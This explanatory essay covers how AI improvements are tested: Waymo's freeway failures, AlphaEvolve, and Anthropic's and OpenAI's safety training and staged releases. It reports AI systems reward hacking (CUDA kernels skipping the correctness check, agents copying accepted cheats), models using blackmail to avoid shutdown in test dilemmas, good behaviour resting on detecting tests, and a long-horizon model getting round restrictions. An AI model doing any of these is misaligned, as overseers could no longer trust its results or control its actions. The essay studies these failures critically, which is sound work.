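Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the time that freeway crashes are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo's 82% figure covers only ordinary streets, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars handle these conditions.

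In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger in San Francisco told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, and that police chased it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The recall report lists more than a dozen of these incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

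According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the recall report gave two possible causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second fault is harder to fix because making cars more willing to stop or swerve for cones could put them in danger from fast traffic. Waymo updated the software and began returning its cars to freeways at the end of July.

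On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other market but continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the Route 101 entries had caused no collisions or injuries.

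Part of the danger is that all the cars receive the same updates and can share the same faults. Seven of them drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day in May. An unusual arrangement of cones that confuses one human driver won't necessarily confuse the next six, but it can lead one Waymo after another into the same mistake until someone intervenes.

The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Most freeway miles contain no construction, so the number of closures its cars handle correctly would be better evidence than total mileage. By the 3/r formula, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures without entering one to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The closures would have to be different, because passing the same one repeatedly would show little about how the cars handle others. Simulation could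 supply many of them, if engineers can anticipate how road crews will set up real ones.

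## Automated improvement: AI systems that rewrite programs to raise a score

At Waymo, engineers study an error and decide how to change the software. In program search, a language model proposes the change, another program scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Nobody has to study the failures, so the search can try thousands of versions in days. The scoring program has to be very reliable, because with that many attempts the search will probably find any flaw in it that raises the score.

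### How AlphaEvolve searches

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts the system may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.

In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and several others from a database and gives them, with their scores, to a language model. The model writes edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluation function on the new program, and stores the program and its scores in the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the evaluation function measuring fitness.

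Training a spam filter requires a loss that shows which way to move each weight. Program search needs only a score, so it can improve ordinary code that has no weights. But it can get stuck if it keeps only the best program so far, because a worse program may lead to a much better one. AlphaEvolve's database therefore keeps a variety of programs. In one experiment, the researchers turned off this part of the system and asked the model to improve the same starting program repeatedly, and the results were worse on both problems they tried.

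### A record in matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method, which works for complex numbers, was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

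The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the method also works on blocks of numbers. For matrices with 4ᵏ rows, the number of multiplications falls from 49ᵏ to 48ᵏ, which is about 10% fewer at 1,024 rows (k = 5). The method is less useful in practice for real numbers, because a complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. The score combined the fewest multiplications the program reached with the share of random starting points from which it reached that number. Including this share meant that a program could score higher by becoming more reliable, even before it set a record.

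This evaluation was hard to game. The method does 48 multiplications, each of a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, then adds up the products with further weights to get the answer. It is correct if 4,096 coefficients match exactly, which a computer can check immediately. The evaluation function rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so an approximate method could not pass.

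The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one. The previous record was 592.

### Savings in Google's data centres

Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has processor time to spare, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing which machine should run a job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

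−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25. The rule therefore prefers machines where the job uses up both resources at a similar rate.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used and installed it across all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad version might have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to an unsuitable machine.

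AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that does a particular calculation on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve changed how this one divides large matrices into pieces, without changing the arithmetic. The researchers collected matrix sizes from real use, then used half of them in the search and the other half for testing. The kernel became 23% faster on average and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which suggests that the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time.

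Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, lists later results. AlphaEvolve's changes to a program that corrects DNA sequencing data reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. A neural network for managing electricity grids found workable solutions more than 88% of the time, up from 14%. Quantum circuits for simulating molecules had a tenth of the error of earlier designs, and FM Logistic made its delivery routes 10.4% more efficient. Google also regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. AlphaEvolve became generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

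A company selected this list from its own successes, and the list gives few details about the tests or failed attempts. Some of the measures are also proxies. For example, a workable plan for a power grid respects the limits of the equipment but may not be the cheapest.

People who use program search still have to decide what counts as a good result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. They learned what they wanted partly by seeing unwanted results, as did the people who changed their criteria while grading a chatbot's answers.

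### The CUDA Engineer's impossible speed-ups

In February 2025, three months before AlphaEvolve's release, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a similar system for writing faster kernels. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 neural network operations written with PyTorch, a standard software library. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips.) Each new kernel had to produce the same output as the PyTorch version, within a small tolerance. The system then prompted language models with up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, to write better ones.

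The median speed-up over PyTorch was 1.34 times, but Lange and colleagues also advertised speed-ups of up to 381 times on particular operations. Sakana had published the kernels, so outsiders could run them. According to a company statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, a reader with the username main_horse did so and helped show that the system had found a way to cheat. Sakana explained that a memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system had also found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks.

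Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common fault of this type. The evaluation code computes the right answer, then runs the new kernel and reads its output from the same area of memory. If the kernel does nothing, the right answer is still there, so the kernel passes and appears extremely fast. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published six days before Sakana's paper, reports a similar case. METR's researchers inspected the kernels by hand and removed one that was much too fast, probably because it had picked up the reference answer from memory.

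Selection makes such a fault worse. A kernel that does all the work might run 1.5 times as fast as the original, while one that skips the work can appear to run 100 times as fast. Once a model happens to write a kernel that skips the work, the search ranks it first and can show it to the models as an example to build on.

A simple calculation can catch the most extreme cases. A kernel has to read its input, and a leading graphics chip of the time could read about three terabytes a second from its main memory. A kernel that seems to process a gigabyte of new data in much less than a third of a millisecond can't have read it all.

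Sakana apologised, strengthened its evaluation code and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. Sakana later replaced its original announcement with the abstract of a new paper.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks that kernels could exploit. A single 381-fold result among 250 tasks raises the average by about 1.5 but barely affects the median, so the original paper's median was a better guide than its headline figures.

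The researchers also built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on different inputs and starting values and measures its speed in several ways. The system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's on some tasks. Its gains were partly real, but far smaller than the original announcement suggested.

Other stricter tests have reduced reported gains. According to Turing, a company that sells services to AI developers, the best model's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times on Meta's revised version of KernelBench, meaning its kernels were on average slower than the ones they were meant to replace. But Meta had also chosen a faster baseline, so the drop doesn't show how much of the original gain came from cheating.

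Adding hidden tests may not be enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking by coding agents. A language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Reading the winning program, as METR did, can reveal a trick that nobody thought to test for.

### When a computer checks every step

Tests can try a kernel on only some of its possible inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a statement and its proof as code. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. An AI system can use these rejections as feedback and try again without a person judging each attempt.

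People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, states that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If someone accidentally wrote a statement only about zeros with a real part greater than 1, it would be true and easy to prove, because there are no such zeros. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would not settle the Riemann hypothesis.

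Definitions can cause the same trouble. For example, Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something slightly different in Lean. Reviewers therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. They also have to check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which Lean can list automatically. This is much less work than checking every step of a long proof by hand.

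Proof works only for goals that people can state exactly, such as two programs always giving the same output. Even for AlphaEvolve's work on kernels, a proof would show only that the kernels gave the right answers, and Google would still have to measure their speed on real chips.

### Do the gains last when new tasks arrive?

Even when every task is checked perfectly, an improvement on those tasks may not help with others. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) studied this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents solve problems by typing commands into a computer. All the agents used GPT-5.5, and the study tested three automated methods for improving the scaffold around the model, including its instructions.

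GEPA had a language model study what went wrong, then rewrote the instructions. Meta Harness had a coding agent edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL could change the instructions or the code, but rejected any change that made the agent fail tasks it had previously solved, much as Waymo's regression tests check for new failures. All three researchers work for RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL.

In the first phase, each method had 200 practice runs to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks. The researchers then tested the agents, without further changes, on those tasks plus 10 new ones. In the second phase, each method had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.

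| Method | 12 tasks after phase 1 | 22 tasks before phase 2 | 22 tasks after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

All three methods helped on the first 12 tasks, but GEPA's agent then did slightly worse than the original agent on the full set. Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL both transferred its gains to new tasks and kept improving.

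However, the middle column combines old and new tasks. The researchers ran each agent twice per task, so the percentages can be converted to counts. On the 10 new tasks, the original agent passed 10 of 20 runs, GEPA's agent passed 7, RELAI-VCL's 13 and Meta Harness's 14. Meta Harness's agent did best on these tasks, though it had gained only one pass on the first 12. With so few runs, chance could explain any of these gaps.

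The final column provides little evidence about transfer, because by then every method had practised on all 22 tasks. RELAI-VCL finished only two passes ahead of GEPA. It could also change more parts of the scaffold than the other methods, so the experiment can't show that it succeeded because it rejected harmful changes.

The instructions GEPA wrote are better evidence that it overfitted. They grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second, and the additions included lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness instead made general repairs, such as better handling of badly formed commands. A reader could have seen this difference before anyone tested the agents on new tasks.

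Training can overfit to a set of rules as well as to a set of tasks. Wang and colleagues cite IFBench, a 2025 benchmark by Pyatkin and others that tests whether language models follow precise instructions. A program can easily check instructions such as "use fewer than 100 words" or "don't use commas", which makes them convenient for training. But Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained on a small set of these instructions became good at following them and still did poorly on new ones.

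### How cheating spreads between agents

In a program search, the models see earlier programs that scored well. Teams of coding agents often share their work too, which can spread reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer only for that test's input.

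Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that the example caused the cheating, since agents may cheat more on some problems whether or not they see an example. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record for some agents and not for others. Without a planted cheat, 44% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat in the record, 96% did. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

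The high starting rate of 44% probably came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests. This was an accurate description of the grader, but it was enough to weaken an explicit rule. Among single agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading the sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was missing.

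Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, probably in part because it showed them how to pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who were then shown these cheats also cheated. A system that catches a cheat may therefore also need to remove it from the shared record, though Vaid hasn't tested this.

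Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

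Vaid's problems were impossible to solve honestly, which creates a stronger incentive to cheat than most work does. But faulty tests are common enough in real software and in benchmarks such as SWE-bench that agents will meet similar situations. A program search could be especially vulnerable to cheating because it shows models the highest-scoring work, though Vaid did not study one.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be chance. In larger networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbours on the first problem, none of the 3,055 agents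 cheated on the second. Vaid never changed the models' weights, so the experiments don't show whether training on accepted cheats would make the cheating last.

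## Anthropic's safety training: passing a test and behaving well elsewhere

Safety training can overfit to a test, just as GEPA's instructions filled up with lessons about particular tasks. If a language model behaves badly in a test and developers train it on similar cases until it passes, it may have learned only how to act in that kind of case. The developers can then no longer rely on the test to reveal bad behaviour elsewhere.

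Anthropic faced this problem in 2025. Its researchers had put language models into fictional dilemmas where a model could protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong. In the best-known dilemma, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models from many developers, including Anthropic's own Claude 4, misbehaved in such tests, and that some used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

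In a longer paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked whether Claude 4's training had accidentally encouraged this behavior or had simply failed to cover it. They concluded that gaps in the training were largely to blame. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so it learned little about how to behave as an agent with access to someone's email. They think it treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name, which fits this explanation.

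### Training on near-copies of the test

The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them, which had learned only to continue text. The test used three dilemmas to measure how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the chance. Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. The base models were made before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they couldn't have read about them.

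The obvious remedy was to train the model on scenarios similar to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Although the transcripts closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then improved the answers by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the AI still refused to do wrong but spent more time explaining its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and training on almost three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

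Training on the near-copies did not improve results on Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for a much wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic had already used this kind of data in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Its good scores may also have depended on recognising tests, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its misalignment rate rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed that ability.

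### Advice, documents and stories

The most efficient training data put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude discusses the trade-offs and suggests ways to speed up approvals, but declines to name a new limit because the people who know the grid should set it.

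These conversations contain no AI under threat and no chance for it to act. They still reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas as much as the largest set of near-copies, with one twenty-eighth of the data:

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with good actions and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
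| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The model trained on advice also performed best overall on an older version of the automated audit, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger near-copy datasets.

A second approach used Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about it, and stories about AIs that behaved well. The researchers trained a base model on these texts, then on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with the best mixture. These rates can't be compared with the 22% in the table, because this experiment began with a less trained model and counted only blackmail.

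Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

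Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. A model learns most of its facts from documents. If it is trained on unfamiliar answers from the assistant, it may learn that the assistant makes things up on this subject.

The researchers trained three versions of a small Claude model on the constitution documents and left a fourth without them. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the first three kept their advantage. In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises made behaviour in the dilemmas improve slightly faster, even though the exercises never required the tools.

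### Why reasons might carry over further

The same good action can follow from many different rules. An AI that refuses to sabotage a rival's work might be following a general rule against deceit, or a narrow one about emails that mention a rival. Explaining the action rules out some of these. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that examples alone don't fully determine a model's values. They gave models documents about different sets of principles, then trained them on identical examples, and the models learned different values.

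Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its first training texts, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, training on an answer that gives good reasons changes the model's picture of the whole character, which then affects its behavior in situations the answer didn't mention. Stories could work in the same way. But the model's attachment to this character is incomplete. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

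The comparison between advice and near-copies doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the answers also differed in quality. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Near-copies with reasons brought it down to 3%, though they used about ten times as much data. Moving the dilemma from the AI to the user was therefore not enough on its own. A cleaner experiment would rewrite the near-copies just as carefully and repeat the audit.

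The dilemmas were also not a fully independent test. The researchers tried many datasets and compared how models trained on them scored on the dilemmas, which leaves room for adaptive overfitting. The advice looked very different from the dilemmas but targeted the same fault, because the model that planned it started from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers. The audit result is better evidence that the training carried over.

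Anthropic has used these methods in every released model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the dilemmas. But it made other changes to training at the same time, so that score doesn't show how much the methods contributed. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if the rest of its training rewards hacking.

### AI agents that design the training

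Trying dozens of datasets takes researchers a long time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). This is similar to program search, except that the agents are improving a training method.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Each reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a method and writes a short paper about it. Another copy of Claude checks the code before a small model with two to seven billion parameters trains for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scores the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents repeat this for up to 48 hours. They can't see the test questions, train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

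The score for each benchmark is what Anthropic calls the percentage of the safety gap closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The program combines the results from its benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its combined score is 43%, while an ordinary average would be 63%. If it makes no improvement on one benchmark, its combined score is zero. This makes it hard for an agent to succeed by fitting one test.

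The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They closed at least 60% for five of the ten faults. These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts, just as Meta's Chatbot Arena score was the best of 27 versions.

Chen and colleagues made the check fairer by hiding one benchmark for each fault from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if each result were a coin toss. They then took the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmarks and tested it in two more ways. It still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also did better on almost all the faults in Petri, an automated audit in which another model tries to bring out bad behaviour through conversation. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did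 not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

Safety training can also make a model less useful, for instance by making it refuse more requests, so the researchers tested academic knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the new model's 95% interval on any of these lay entirely below the old model's. This rule is lenient, because on a 500-question test with scores near 60%, each margin is about 4.3 points, and a drop of eight points could pass. A model that refused more harmless requests might also pass, although the researchers checked for this in their experiments with larger models. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

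Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The humans got no scores to learn from and no second attempt, so the result mainly shows the value of fast feedback. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

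A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, much like the near-copies Anthropic itself had once used. None of the cheats was among the reported methods.

### Why they chose measurable problems

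Chen and colleagues say they chose these faults for three reasons: public benchmarks already exist for them, progress is slow because people have to run each experiment, and a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. Without such a test, a person has to judge the agents' research and may miss its errors.

The last reason is only partly convincing. Language models grade some of these benchmarks, and a benchmark can contain unnoticed flaws, as SWE-bench did. The hidden benchmark and Petri reduce this risk for known kinds of misbehaviour. But the agents can't work on a fault that nobody has measured, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as the first weakness of their approach.

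They also tried it on a model closer to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best set of roughly 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But this time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri no longer served as an independent check. The researchers haven't tested whether the gains would last through long training on other tasks.

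### A less hopeful view from the same company

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside the company's models. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is a judgement, not a new experiment, but it comes from people who investigate Claude's failures. It is also compatible with the other two papers. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over further than others, and Chen and colleagues showed improvement over untrained models. Neither result means that the training carries over to everything an agent might do.

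Recent failures support Lindsey's view. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In July 2026, it published cases of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. A model could behave well in all three of the original dilemmas and still do any of these things.

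### What would show a change in disposition

A disposition is a tendency that holds across many situations, including ones the developers didn't foresee, so running the same dilemma more times can't establish one. By the 3/r formula used for driverless cars, 300 runs without blackmail would suggest a blackmail rate below 1%, but only in that dilemma.

Stronger evidence would come from testing the model in new situations written by people who hadn't seen the training data. Researchers could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the AI's name. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depends on those details. Models trained on near-copies of the original test are useful for checking the audit. If they score as well on it as better-trained models do, the audit is probably too similar to that test.

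Developers can also learn from how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on a test of whether they respect warnings also tended to do better in real use, although the rates differed. The company also has new models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, to compare them on the same realistic tasks. Rare failures may not appear in either kind of data, and monitors miss some that do.

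Researchers can also look for the reason behind a model's good behavior. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. If a model refuses to blackmail someone because it has detected a test, the refusal is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

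OpenAI uses AI agents to search for model failures by changing a task, watching the model's response and trying again. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. When a search exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company adds a new test. If developers then train models on similar cases, they will need different cases to find out whether the training worked.

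## OpenAI's staged releases and the dispute over learning safety from failures

Developers can write tests only for faults they have thought of. To find others, OpenAI uses iterative deployment, releasing AI systems in stages, often to a small group first, and using what goes wrong to make the next stage safer. Critics agree that this works for most technology but doubt that it will work for an AI powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, because its first serious failure might leave nobody able to try again.

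### Why OpenAI releases in stages

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. It thought people would therefore learn little about AGI from weaker systems, so it practised for AGI's arrival by treating each model more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require. For example, it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI explains that it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and that developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

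OpenAI releases its models in stages because it doesn't believe theory can predict every problem or that laboratory experiments can reveal them all. It also wants to give society time to adapt, an argument it had already made in *Our approach to AI safety*. But it accepts that lessons from older models may not hold for newer ones, and that it may have to limit a dangerous model to trusted users or release only the technology the model invents.

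Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in this document. He also objected that the document tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the document strong given its assumptions but disputes several of them in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

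The policy works only if dangerous faults appear while they are still small, and if the company notices and can undo them. OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but only after it had reached ChatGPT's users.

### Failures that the tests had missed

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, in pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised and got round the company's restrictions. OpenAI's tests before the internal release had not revealed these failures.

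One reason is that OpenAI had designed many of its tests for models that work for shorter periods. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of overstepping its limits at each action, it will do so in 0.2% of tasks with 20 actions and 39% of tasks with 5,000. The real difference may be larger, because this calculation treats the actions as independent. Earlier models tended to give up and return to the user when something blocked them, while the new one often kept looking for another way.

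OpenAI's controls also checked actions one at a time. Each step in a series can look acceptable even when the series leads to something the user would never have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

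OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. After several weeks, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

The replay is weak evidence that the safeguards will catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed them in response to these same incidents. Anthropic's models similarly learned to pass a test by training on near-copies of it, but did not improve on a broader audit. The weeks of renewed use are a better check, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tasks they included. By the 3/r formula, 1,000 varied tasks without a serious failure would suggest a serious failure rate below 0.3%, but only for similar tasks and for failures the monitor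 can detect.

OpenAI also reports an encouraging result, though it gives no figures. When the model improved on the tests built from incidents, it behaved more safely in real use. Developers need to know whether improvement on any such test carries over to real use.

### Replaying real conversations before release

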